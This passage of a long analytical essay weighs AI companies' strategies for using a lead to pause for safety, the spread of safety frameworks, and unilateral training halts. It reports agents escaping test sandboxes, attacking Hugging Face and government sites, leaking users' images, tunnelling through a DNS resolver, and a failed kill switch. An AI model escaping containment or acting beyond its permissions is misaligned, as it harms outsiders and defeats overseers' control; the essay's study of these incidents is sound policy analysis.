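| A thief copies the model as the pause begins | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 times | 0 |
| All the leading American companies stop, with China eight months behind | 8 | 1 | 7 | 5 times | 35 |

Amodei has said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a three-month lead is about as much as a single company can expect. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic will have less than a month of lead to use. The last row shows why Alexander wants the careful companies to act together. That scenario requires every American company near the frontier to join, including those not considered safety-minded.

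Even the basic example gives less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The comparison understates the shortfall, because he means calendar time, during which AI would be speeding up the research.

But the calculation leaves out the rest of the company. A developer that normally uses a tenth of its research computing for safety could use nearly all of it for safety during a pause, almost ten times as much. Its staff would adjust more slowly, since someone who has spent years making models more capable may need weeks of the two-month pause to become useful in alignment research.

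Recursive self-improvement might not lengthen the pause, even if it turns a small lead in capability into a huge one. If a rival follows the same path three months later, the gap in capability grows as progress gets faster, but the rival still reaches each level three months after the leader. The pause gets longer only if the leader can do something its rival can't repeat, such as buying far more chips or keeping an important method secret.

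A developer can also use its lead only once. After a two-month pause, its rivals have caught up, so if the next generation of models has a new fault, the developer has no time left to fix it. It could save some of its lead for later, but then the first pause would be shorter.

### How the time disappears

Theft of its model weights would end a developer's lead at once, and the companies in Wang and colleagues' study published very little evidence that they could prevent it. Leads also shrink gradually, because researchers change jobs and rivals can train their own models on the answers of the leader's model, a practice called distillation. A careful developer can prevent distillation by keeping its best model private, but it then gives up some of the revenue that helps it stay ahead.

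The developer also has to recognise when to stop. In November 2026 Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models, according to Michael Parekh's summary of the report. Staff were arguing about whether to keep future models in-house or whether to train new ones at all. If people with access to the models can't agree on whether the dangerous stage has arrived, there is unlikely to be an obvious moment for everyone to stop.

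Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, points out that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence that depends on reasoning about what their rivals will do. He is discussing pauses that companies make conditional on one another, but Plan C has a worse version of the same problem. The evidence of danger is likely to be unclear, and the company will have the most to lose by stopping, because it will be close to the most valuable product anyone has ever made.

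So far, companies have used very little of their leads to make time for safety. Two leading developers paused some training after the rogue-agent incidents of summer 2026. Fortune (2026) describes them as competing to look the most attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lose customers to a more capable rival.

In November Anthropic went further and promised that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is nearly speechless at how inadequate he finds this offer. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the take-off of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Even then, the waits would total only 84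 days.

The real delay would probably be shorter still. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid improvement, AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Older models can presumably continue the research during each wait. Postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates this delay. A company can therefore announce a pause of several weeks and give up hardly any of its lead.

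Protecting a lead also requires secrecy, which can frighten rivals. To outsiders, a project that has stopped to work on safety looks much like one that is about to launch. A foreign government that suspects a launch may speed up its own programme or try to sabotage the leader's. Openness is risky too, since in Tan's model a player that learns its rival is about to win may rush out an unsafe system. The developer needs to prove that it has stopped without revealing how its model works. Amodei's embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, could help if the other side trusted them.

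Another assumption is that AI will speed up safety research. Some of that research has to happen in sequence, because one experiment depends on the result of another, and people need time to check the conclusions. If a fifth of the work stays at human speed and AI does the rest five times as fast, a two-month pause yields 5.6 months' worth of research instead of ten. If half stays at human speed, the pause yields 3.3 months' worth, and even infinitely fast AI couldn't raise that above four.

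Lifland doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, and thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a forum essay, describes a narrower disagreement over whether aligning superintelligence would require a pause of ten years or more. Its author put the chance at 15%, while Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, put it at about 5%. They agreed that this number was central to their dispute. If such a long pause is needed, no company has ever held a lead long enough to provide it.

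### CA23 on Anthropic's strategy

CA23 infers Anthropic's strategy from its behaviour. On this reading, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause, use up its lead on alignment research, let recursive self-improvement proceed, and gamble on a pivotal act.

Amodei describes the company's aims differently. He says its "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and getting competitors to adopt them, and that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he also says the approach works better when the company is at the front, and that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A company with those beliefs could end up doing roughly what CA23 predicts without planning to.

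CA23 argues that the strategy is deeply flawed but begins with six points in its favour. One is that lasting safety from extinction is very hard to achieve, and this is among the few plans for it that anyone has set out in full. That is a good reason to take the plan seriously, though it may still be unlikely to work.

Another point is that the strategy might be the best one available if the risk of misalignment is negligible. But then pausing for alignment research would be pointless, and the only benefit of winning would be control over what the AI is for. CA23 addresses this control next, arguing that people today are not very moral, which gives Anthropic a plausible reason to gather power instead of leaving it to others. This seems to me the weakest of the six points, since the same criticism applies to the people who run Anthropic.

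CA23's remaining points concern what Anthropic has already achieved. It says that Anthropic's models are obviously less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's, that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. The claim about models supports the idea that developers differ in care, although Amodei admits that Anthropic has had incidents similar to OpenAI's, if less severe. Influence over policy helps only if the company uses it well. When a draft AI bill from Anthropic leaked in October 2026, Mowshowitz judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

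None of this answers CA23's objection that Anthropic is unlikely to have even a month to spend. A company could have well-behaved models, political influence and a good effect on its rivals from second or third place. Someone can accept all these reasons to want a careful developer near the front without expecting a long pause at the end.

The short lead is especially difficult for a company that wants to stop at the most capable AI it can control, because that AI would be the most useful for safety research. The company has to guess where that point is while moving at full speed. Its AI will contribute less if it stops too early, but it may already have lost control if it stops too late. With a lead of less than a month, it would have little time to discover a wrong guess.

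### Is Plan C just a politer way to dominate?

Buterin objects that Plan C is in practice the same as an open bid for national dominance. He compares it with a post by an American technology entrepreneur, which he finds domineering and jingoistic. Alexander's version is much more thoughtful, but Buterin argues that in both, people decide that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, and conclude that they should build it faster than anyone else.

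Buterin takes his standard from one of Alexander's own essays from the 2010s, which calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, while violence is symmetric because it works equally well for anyone. Racing for a lead is symmetric in this sense, since chips and talented engineers are as useful to a reckless company as to a careful one. Any developer that believes in its own goodness can follow Plan C, and if they all do, they create the race that the plan was supposed to make safe. Buterin also thinks that AI circles around San Francisco have gone from seeking broad coalitions to trusting small ones. He claims only medium confidence in any of this.

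Alexander replies, in the passage Pace quotes, that he favours bargaining too, but disagrees about what to do when it fails. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender on the grounds that war is evil, or ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace answers with other analogies. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

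These analogies differ over whether the better side adds to the danger. Unlike Ukraine's army, a careful developer's AI might destroy the world if it makes a mistake. Alexander's comparison therefore works only if that AI would be much safer than the one it displaces. Suppose one of two companies is certain to launch, with a 10% chance of catastrophe if it's the careful one and 30% if it's the careless one. Which company wins then matters a great deal, even if they looked similar during the race. If the careful company's risk is really 28%, the winner matters much less, and any speeding-up of the race could easily cancel the benefit.

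The best reply to Buterin is that intentions and limits can produce this kind of difference. A government seeking dominance has no reason to stop when it is winning, whereas Plan C includes a point at which the winner stops. The two plans look alike until then, so the difference depends on what happens afterwards. If the leader alone decides when to stop, the public is relying on the character of a few executives under enormous pressure. Buterin's comparison is much weaker if the company has agreed in advance to a limit that someone else can enforce, but developers have accepted few such limits so far.

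Buterin's own proposals include open access to models, widely distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). These would spread power more widely than Plan C, but open access would also shorten every lead and make misuse harder to prevent.

### Telling a careful developer from one that says it is careful

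Any developer can say that it must build advanced AI first because it will do so most safely. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, another essay from the same online community, distinguishes people who sincerely want to help humanity from those who want status and have talked themselves into the same conclusion. The two groups are hard to tell apart because they work together and absorb one another's beliefs. The essay suggests that status-seekers will make excuses when asked to support the alternative, such as by signing the call to prohibit superintelligence. This test is useful but unreliable, since a sincere person might think a ban unworkable and a cynical company risks little by signing.

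Sincerity may not be enough. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively and even to challenge the American government. That belief might make Anthropic harder to restrain than a company less sure of its own virtue.

A developer's sacrifices are better evidence of how it would use a lead than its beliefs are, provided they are the right sacrifices. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that the release of Anthropic's Mythos model was delayed by four months. But a company can use an unreleased model for its own research, so it loses revenue from a delay without necessarily losing any of its technical lead. Plan C requires a developer to be willing to give up that lead, which is probably a harder sacrifice.

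Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can't check a promise that depends on what a company's leaders believe, but they could check it if the company named in advance the test results that would make it stop, gave embedded evaluators access to those results, and let someone outside management enforce the halt. During the pause, evaluators could also check whether chips and researchers had moved from capabilities to safety, and whether rivals were catching up, since a company that kept its full lead through a long pause may not have stopped its capabilities work.

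## What a careful developer does to its rivals: faster racing and copied safeguards

Plan C assumes that a careful company's rivals are a fixed number of months behind and a fixed amount more dangerous, but competing with them changes how they behave. A careful company brings more money, researchers and results into the field, which can make its rivals hurry. Its rivals can also become safer by copying its precautions. Whether the company lowers the danger overall depends partly on which effect is larger.

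### Three companies founded for safety

People who worried about advanced AI helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind came first, in London in 2010. One co-founder, Shane Legg, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Another, Demis Hassabis, has said that as superintelligence gets closer, it might be best to stop improving AI systems and study them in minute detail. In a 2022 Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander speculates that DeepMind hoped to gather the best researchers in one place under cautious leaders, so that nobody would have to race.

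Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI was founded partly in reaction. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In the email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he proposed recruiting many of the field's top 50 or so researchers and having a non-profit hold the technology on behalf of the world. That November Altman suggested bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails OpenAI later published. OpenAI launched the following month. Its founders' distrust of DeepMind was also personal. Tom's Hardware quotes a 2016 email in which Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he feared that Hassabis might create an AI dictatorship.

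Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to set up what they presented as an even more safety-conscious company, much as OpenAI's founders had set up a safety-minded rival to Google. Alexander writes that most of an early $580 million investment came from people who found Anthropic's pitch convincing. Musk started another competitor, xAI, in 2023. In 2026 he told The Economist that the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic's later split from it had unintentionally sped up the race he had hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

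Each new company after DeepMind could argue that somebody will build this technology, that the people in front can't be trusted with it, and that there should therefore be another competitor. But the same argument can always justify one more competitor, so anyone who distrusts Anthropic can use it to justify a fifth company.

### How much each one sped things up

A new company takes much of what it uses from the rest of the field. Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's early researchers would probably have worked on AI elsewhere, and when chips are scarce, one company's purchases leave fewer for the others. But a new company also brings in money that investors wouldn't have given to existing laboratories, produces some results sooner, and puts pressure on its rivals.

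OpenAI added to the competitive pressure before it had done any research. Its founders planned to announce $100 million in funding, but Musk wanted $1 billion so that they wouldn't sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook, according to emails quoted by Fortune (2024). The non-profit eventually raised only about $135 million. DeepMind seems to have taken OpenAI seriously. Altman wrote that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to try to kill the project (Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*).

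Results can speed up rivals even if a company keeps its methods secret, because they show that something is possible. In an essay from early 2022, Hobbhahn and Räuker list this as one way safety-minded work can accidentally accelerate AI. They cite a claim by EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, that OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 the moment it published the paper describing it. The figure is rhetorical, but the point is plausible. ChatGPT had a similar effect in November 2022. Google had been holding back its own chatbots and announced one for the public about ten weeks later.

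OpenAI therefore probably sped up the field more than the other two. It created competition where one company had been dominant, and then twice showed its rivals what to build. But Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, in 2017, so the main ingredient existed without OpenAI. OpenAI might have sped up the field by one year or by five. DeepMind's contribution is even harder to isolate, since much of it came from alarming the people who founded OpenAI.

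Anthropic joined a race that was already under way, so its arrival may have mattered less than what it did later. Zarkesh (2026) writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh, who led an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic before leaving in 2026, believes the company has accelerated the race significantly by pushing the frontier itself, giving Chinese companies strong models to distil, and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement.

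This is informed testimony, but it includes no estimate of how much time was lost, and OpenAI and Google had their own reasons to automate research. But the direction of the effect isn't in dispute, and Amodei himself writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

### How good practice is supposed to spread

Amodei's answer is the race to the top, in which a careful company's practices can spread to its rivals. He says that other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and that detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. He also says that responsible practices attract talented people, and that rivals notice when they lose such people.

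Amodei describes the recruitment channel most concretely. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has hired came because of some particular practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down what it was. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

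He doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check his claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the dynamic but thinks it could mislead rivals. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety work, so the company they turn down may overestimate how much recruits care about safety. If so, the effect could fade once rivals notice they can hire well without these practices.

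The evidence is better for published techniques. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, including classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic says some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers for bioweapons. Those companies might have done this anyway, because their models were also becoming more dangerous, but a working example must have made it easier.

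Customers can push developers toward safeguards or away from them. Constantin reports Amodei's complaint that rivals sometimes cite Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a reason to choose them instead. Zarkesh describes how Anthropic decided to drop "zero data retention", an arrangement under which it doesn't keep business customers' data, and then reversed the decision. Zarkesh counts this as a safety policy that gave way to competitive pressure.

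Public risk analysis has been the most disappointing way to influence others. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

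### The spread of safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are the best test of the race to the top because their dates and contents are public. In a framework, a developer describes how it will test models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one and wrote that it hoped the policy would be "a prototype for other companies" (Anthropic).

| Date | Event | Companies with a framework |
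|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; days later, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promise to publish one | 3 |
| March 2025 | Nine more companies have published | 12 |
| December 2025 | No further company has published | 12 |

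Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a few months. OpenAI did so in three months, but Google DeepMind took eight.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) breaks the twelve frameworks down into nine elements. The three pioneers' frameworks contain all of them, while the nine later companies were more selective.

| Element | Later frameworks that include it (of 9) |
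|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 9 |
| Some form of accountability | 9 |
| A process for updating the policy | 9 |
| Protection of model weights | 8 |
| Capability thresholds that trigger precautions | 6 |
| A schedule for testing | 6 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 4 |

The elements that every company copied can be satisfied with vague wording. Fewer companies included commitments to stop development or the kind of testing most likely to produce bad news. Only Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company, included all nine elements. Amazon and xAI included no condition for halting development.

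Even these counts make some of the followers' safeguards look stronger than they are, because METR records only whether an element is present. METR's excerpt from xAI's framework refers to thresholds that the company "may utilize". The framework of Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, which are real harms but not the catastrophes that Anthropic's policy addressed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frameworks also differ in how often companies test their models, how much margin they leave before a threshold, and whether they would delete a dangerous model's weights or only pause its development.

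Some followers improved on Anthropic's original framework. By late 2025 Google DeepMind's framework treated misalignment and harmful manipulation as separate dangers, while Anthropic's list had neither. Anthropic added a category for sabotage by AI models in February 2026. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is more effective and costs about the same, which GovAI welcomed as support for a race to the top. But companies can copy weaker commitments as easily as stronger ones, and several have loosened their commitments to pause.

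### Why the others followed

Other developers may have had reasons besides Anthropic's example for adopting similar policies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts that METR introduced the idea, helped Anthropic develop its policy, and published a general proposal for others later the same month. Without Anthropic, METR might have found another company to go first. Developers were also under pressure from governments. Before the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. OpenAI's framework appeared a month after the summit.

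The Seoul summit looks like the main reason the nine later companies published frameworks. The companies that signed there promised to publish before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. More than half of all the frameworks came out in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and all nine had appeared by March. No other company published one in the rest of the year. Four more companies had signed after the summit, making 20 in all, and all twelve that published were signatories. If pressure from recruits and customers had been the main reason, the frameworks would probably have appeared more gradually, and some would probably have come from companies that hadn't signed.

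Promising governments a safety framework didn't guarantee that a company would publish one, either. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that still hadn't, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Z.ai's technical capability advanced faster than its published safety commitments. In October 2026 Anthropic said that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model nearly matched its own Mythos at exploiting software flaws, only eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos-class models.

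Laws have since made many of the copied safeguards compulsory. California requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. The European Union's code of practice asks its signatories to define at least one level of risk that a model hasn't yet reached. Both rules are at least partly connected to the race to the top, because legislators find it easier to require what companies already do. Amodei says that Anthropic, which supported the California bill, argued for a stronger version than the one that passed (Mowshowitz).

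Anthropic and METR probably supplied an early template, and governments then got most of the industry to adopt some version of it. That is a real achievement, though a smaller one than Amodei's account implies. What companies adopted were documents, and nobody has shown how much publishing a framework reduced the danger from a company's models.

More recent copying is harder to credit to one company. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed two safety principles for the industry within hours of Amodei's second essay on pacing, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). But OpenAI had published a safety framework covering a model's whole life cycle on 18 November, and Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that OpenAI had been assessing the risks of internal training and deployment since the summer. Zarkesh praises OpenAI for publishing closely guarded figures on how well its base models predict text,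 even though it had no assurance that competitors would do the same. If OpenAI sometimes sets the example, the industry depends less on Anthropic to do so.

### Adding up the two effects

A simple formula brings the two effects together. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if a rival builds powerful AI first, and c the risk if the careful company does. Without the careful company, the total risk is r. If it joins, it comes first with probability q. Its example cuts its rivals' risk by m, and the acceleration it causes adds a to the risk whoever wins. The total risk is then qc + (1 − q)(r − m) + a. Subtracting r gives the change that the company makes:

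a − q(r − c) − (1 − q)m

Suppose the company has a 40% chance of being first, its risk is 20%, its rivals' risk is 30%, and acceleration adds 5 percentage points. Without imitation, the change is 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.01, so the company raises the risk by one percentage point. If its example also cuts its rivals' risk by 3 points, the change falls by 0.6 × 0.03 to −0.008, so the company lowers the risk by 0.8 points. These numbers are illustrative, and modest changes to them reverse the answer. The table keeps r at 0.30.

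| Case | q | c | a | m | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | +0.010 |
| Some imitation | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.008 |
| The careful company is barely safer | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.03 | +0.024 |
| Rivals copy a retreat | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.01 | +0.016 |
| The company follows instead of leading | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.008 |

Nobody has measured any of these quantities well. The value of *a* depends on how much sooner advanced AI arrives because of the company, and how much safety work would have reduced the risk in that time. Raising the risk from 30% to 35% takes an acceleration of about a year and a half if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, but less than three months if it removes half.

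The gap between r and c is just as uncertain. The Future of Life Institute grades Anthropic above OpenAI, but its grades aren't probabilities. Jacob Coxon, who did pretraining research at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that neither was acting responsibly (Revkin 2026, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*). The companies are also poorly placed to judge the gap. Zarkesh argues that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, because its reason for pushing the frontier weakens as they look more trustworthy.

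The formula also shows that a careful company has less reason to insist on coming first if it succeeds in starting a race to the top, in which rivals copy its safeguards. Once rivals have copied some of them, the company's winning lowers the risk by only r − c − m, or 7 points in the example with imitation. If they copied enough to become equally safe, its winning would not lower the risk at all.

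Amodei admits that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the field, so a higher q and m come with a higher a. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies this tradeoff, although the company has handled it imperfectly.

Mowshowitz replies that the standard rivals are copying is too low. In his view, Amodei has to believe that competent management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, and Mowshowitz doesn't think they can. Suppose he is right, and the risk is 90% with a rival in front and 85% with Anthropic. With q still at 0.4, 3 points of acceleration and 2 points of imitation, Anthropic's presence would reduce the total risk only from 90% to 89.8%, leaving catastrophe almost as likely as before.

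He adds that a company can race to the top from second place. After the White House announced an accord on superintelligence in 2026, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei has since conceded that the company could have handled this better, and a footnote in his November essay says the race to the top still works from behind, but less powerfully. In the last row of the table, a follower has a smaller chance of winning and less influence over its rivals, but it causes less acceleration and lowers the risk by exactly as much as the leader does in the second row. This result depends on how much acceleration the company avoids by staying behind. If its rivals would go just as fast without it in front, it gives up influence and prevents almost no acceleration.

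## Stopping or slowing alone

A developer can go slower than its rivals without a treaty or a law. It can postpone a training run, keep a new model out of its own research, hold back a release, or stop capability work altogether. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried milder versions of this in 2026. That autumn, people who mostly agree that AI is dangerous argued heatedly over whether the two companies should go much further and stop even if nobody joined them.

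### OpenAI halts its own training

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model in sandboxes, test environments that normally have no internet connection. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents found a way out and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a popular online library of AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the agents had picked out Hugging Face as a possible source of models and data they needed to complete an internal test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

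OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut the agents down. It has since acknowledged dozens more incidents in which agents it was testing did unauthorised things online. Some of the agents' attacks affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and some agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

OpenAI first stopped every run in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let each kind of work resume as it was checked. From late July it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered evidence of alignment from smaller runs. The statement mentions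 "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figures for either. The 20% overhead for monitoring applies only to the computing power that runs the models OpenAI monitors.

OpenAI had a different concern about Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the attack. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which a model can, for example, invent and carry out attacks on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed work on the model and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

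OpenAI was following a rule it had already written into its *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during the development of a model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. This counts in favour of written promises, because OpenAI slowed down before it was sure that the model had reached that level. But the same document lets OpenAI's leaders reject the recommendations of its safety advisers, and the slowdown was short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

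The next halt came within weeks. On 20 September, an agent being tested on its ability to search for information found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send queries to a public chatbot. This was much less harmful than the July attack, but it happened after OpenAI had strengthened its sandboxes, and Kahn concludes that the improvements were insufficient. OpenAI said it would not resume until it had confirmed the repair and done more adversarial testing.

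千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report on a Beijing news site, reports that the halt covered training, evaluation and any use of the newest models with tools, while ChatGPT and the services OpenAI sells to other companies carried on. An alarm went off within 15 minutes of the escape and reached human reviewers three minutes later, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI's reward system already penalised such behaviour, but the company decided never to restart the run in which the escape happened and to begin a new one with more alignment work.

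A leading developer can therefore stop expensive training at short notice, twice in three months, and remain a leading developer, although people often talk as if any pause would finish a company. But OpenAI stopped to repair faults in its own systems, and continuing would have risked more attacks on outsiders, which any company would struggle to justify. The pauses are weaker evidence of whether it would stop if its systems seemed to be working and the only reason was a more distant danger.

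Sam Altman wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". The company did not ask others to stop too. Its two-week pause had apparently ended by the time it published the statement, so rivals had no chance to respond while the pause lasted.

### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

That summer, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached real systems outside the tests, in environments with misconfigured networks. According to 千龙网, the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. The word "non-essential" suggests that its most important training runs continued.

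On 30 November Amodei announced a delay that no incident had forced on Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect model weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) says Anthropic moved the start from November to January and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then.

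In the same essay, Amodei describes the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model in capability research as an experiment and a first small step. He says the period may grow, though it is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days he would like the law to require of everyone.

Häggström's total of 84 days for six such waits rests on assumptions that favour Anthropic. He assumes that nothing advances during the waits and that no stored-up progress arrives when they end, and he thinks six may be a gross overestimate of the number of generations remaining. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but after seeing the numbers he decided that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

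The 84 days also depend on Anthropic being far enough ahead. If a rival is 30 days behind and doesn't slow down, the first dangerous system will arrive at most 30 days later than it otherwise would, however long Anthropic waits. If Anthropic is in second place, its waits don't delay the first dangerous system, though they may still give the company time to make its own model safer.

Amodei had already defended the longer of the two measures, writing that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. This is hard to reconcile with Lifland's estimate of two or three days.

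Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Six weeks is the delay to one training run, and two or three days is the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities. If Lifland is right, Anthropic has given up only a few days of its technical lead, although releasing a product later may cost it more in sales. If Anthropic has really given up six weeks of progress, the world could gain as much as six weeks, provided Anthropic leads by that much. A pause that barely slows the leader can't slow the frontier much. It could still improve security, because putting protections in place before a new model exists could prevent the theft of its weights even if research hardly slows.

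Amodei thinks a longer wait would be better but won't wait longer without assurance that competitors will do the same. Häggström's main complaint is that if you are on track to destroy the world, you should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever others do.

### Alexander's case against stopping unilaterally

Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* addresses a broader demand than delaying a training run. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Alexander defines "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" as three demands. Companies that worry about alignment must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Employees who worry about it must quit, even if they work on alignment and think their company is better than its competitors. Countries that worry about it, such as a future United States, must ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if China continues. Alexander adds that people who hold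 these views have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

He argues that if a global pause, his first choice, doesn't happen, survival may depend on Plan C, which needs careful companies near the front with careful people inside them. A campaign that persuades those companies and people to leave would weaken this fallback in order to improve the odds of a pause. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander also thinks the campaign hurts the chances of a pause.

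Alexander thinks this trade makes sense only to someone who accepts some combination of four claims: that alignment is nearly hopeless, or at least is under Plan C; that racing under these conditions is wrong in itself; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations help bring about a pause.

Nicholas Decker agrees with Alexander for a slightly different reason. He expects that if the leaders pause now, trailing companies will catch up and everyone will then adopt riskier strategies. He also thinks AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years. If he is right about that, stopping in 2026 would use up a lead that might be much more useful in 2029. Anyone who shares Amodei's fear of a serious disaster within six to twelve months has less reason to save the lead for later.

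Alexander also makes everyday comparisons with party politics and social media. He considers American politics vicious but supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and he wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out partway through a race and let Republicans win. He thinks Twitter is terrible but stays on it, because if all the honest people left, bad ones would dominate public discussion. Pace quotes these comparisons and replies with a hypothetical company that works on AI safety while a competitor builds a doomsday device. The first company then decides to build one too, because it believes its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. Pace asks whether an employee should stay there.

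### What counts as a good enough reason

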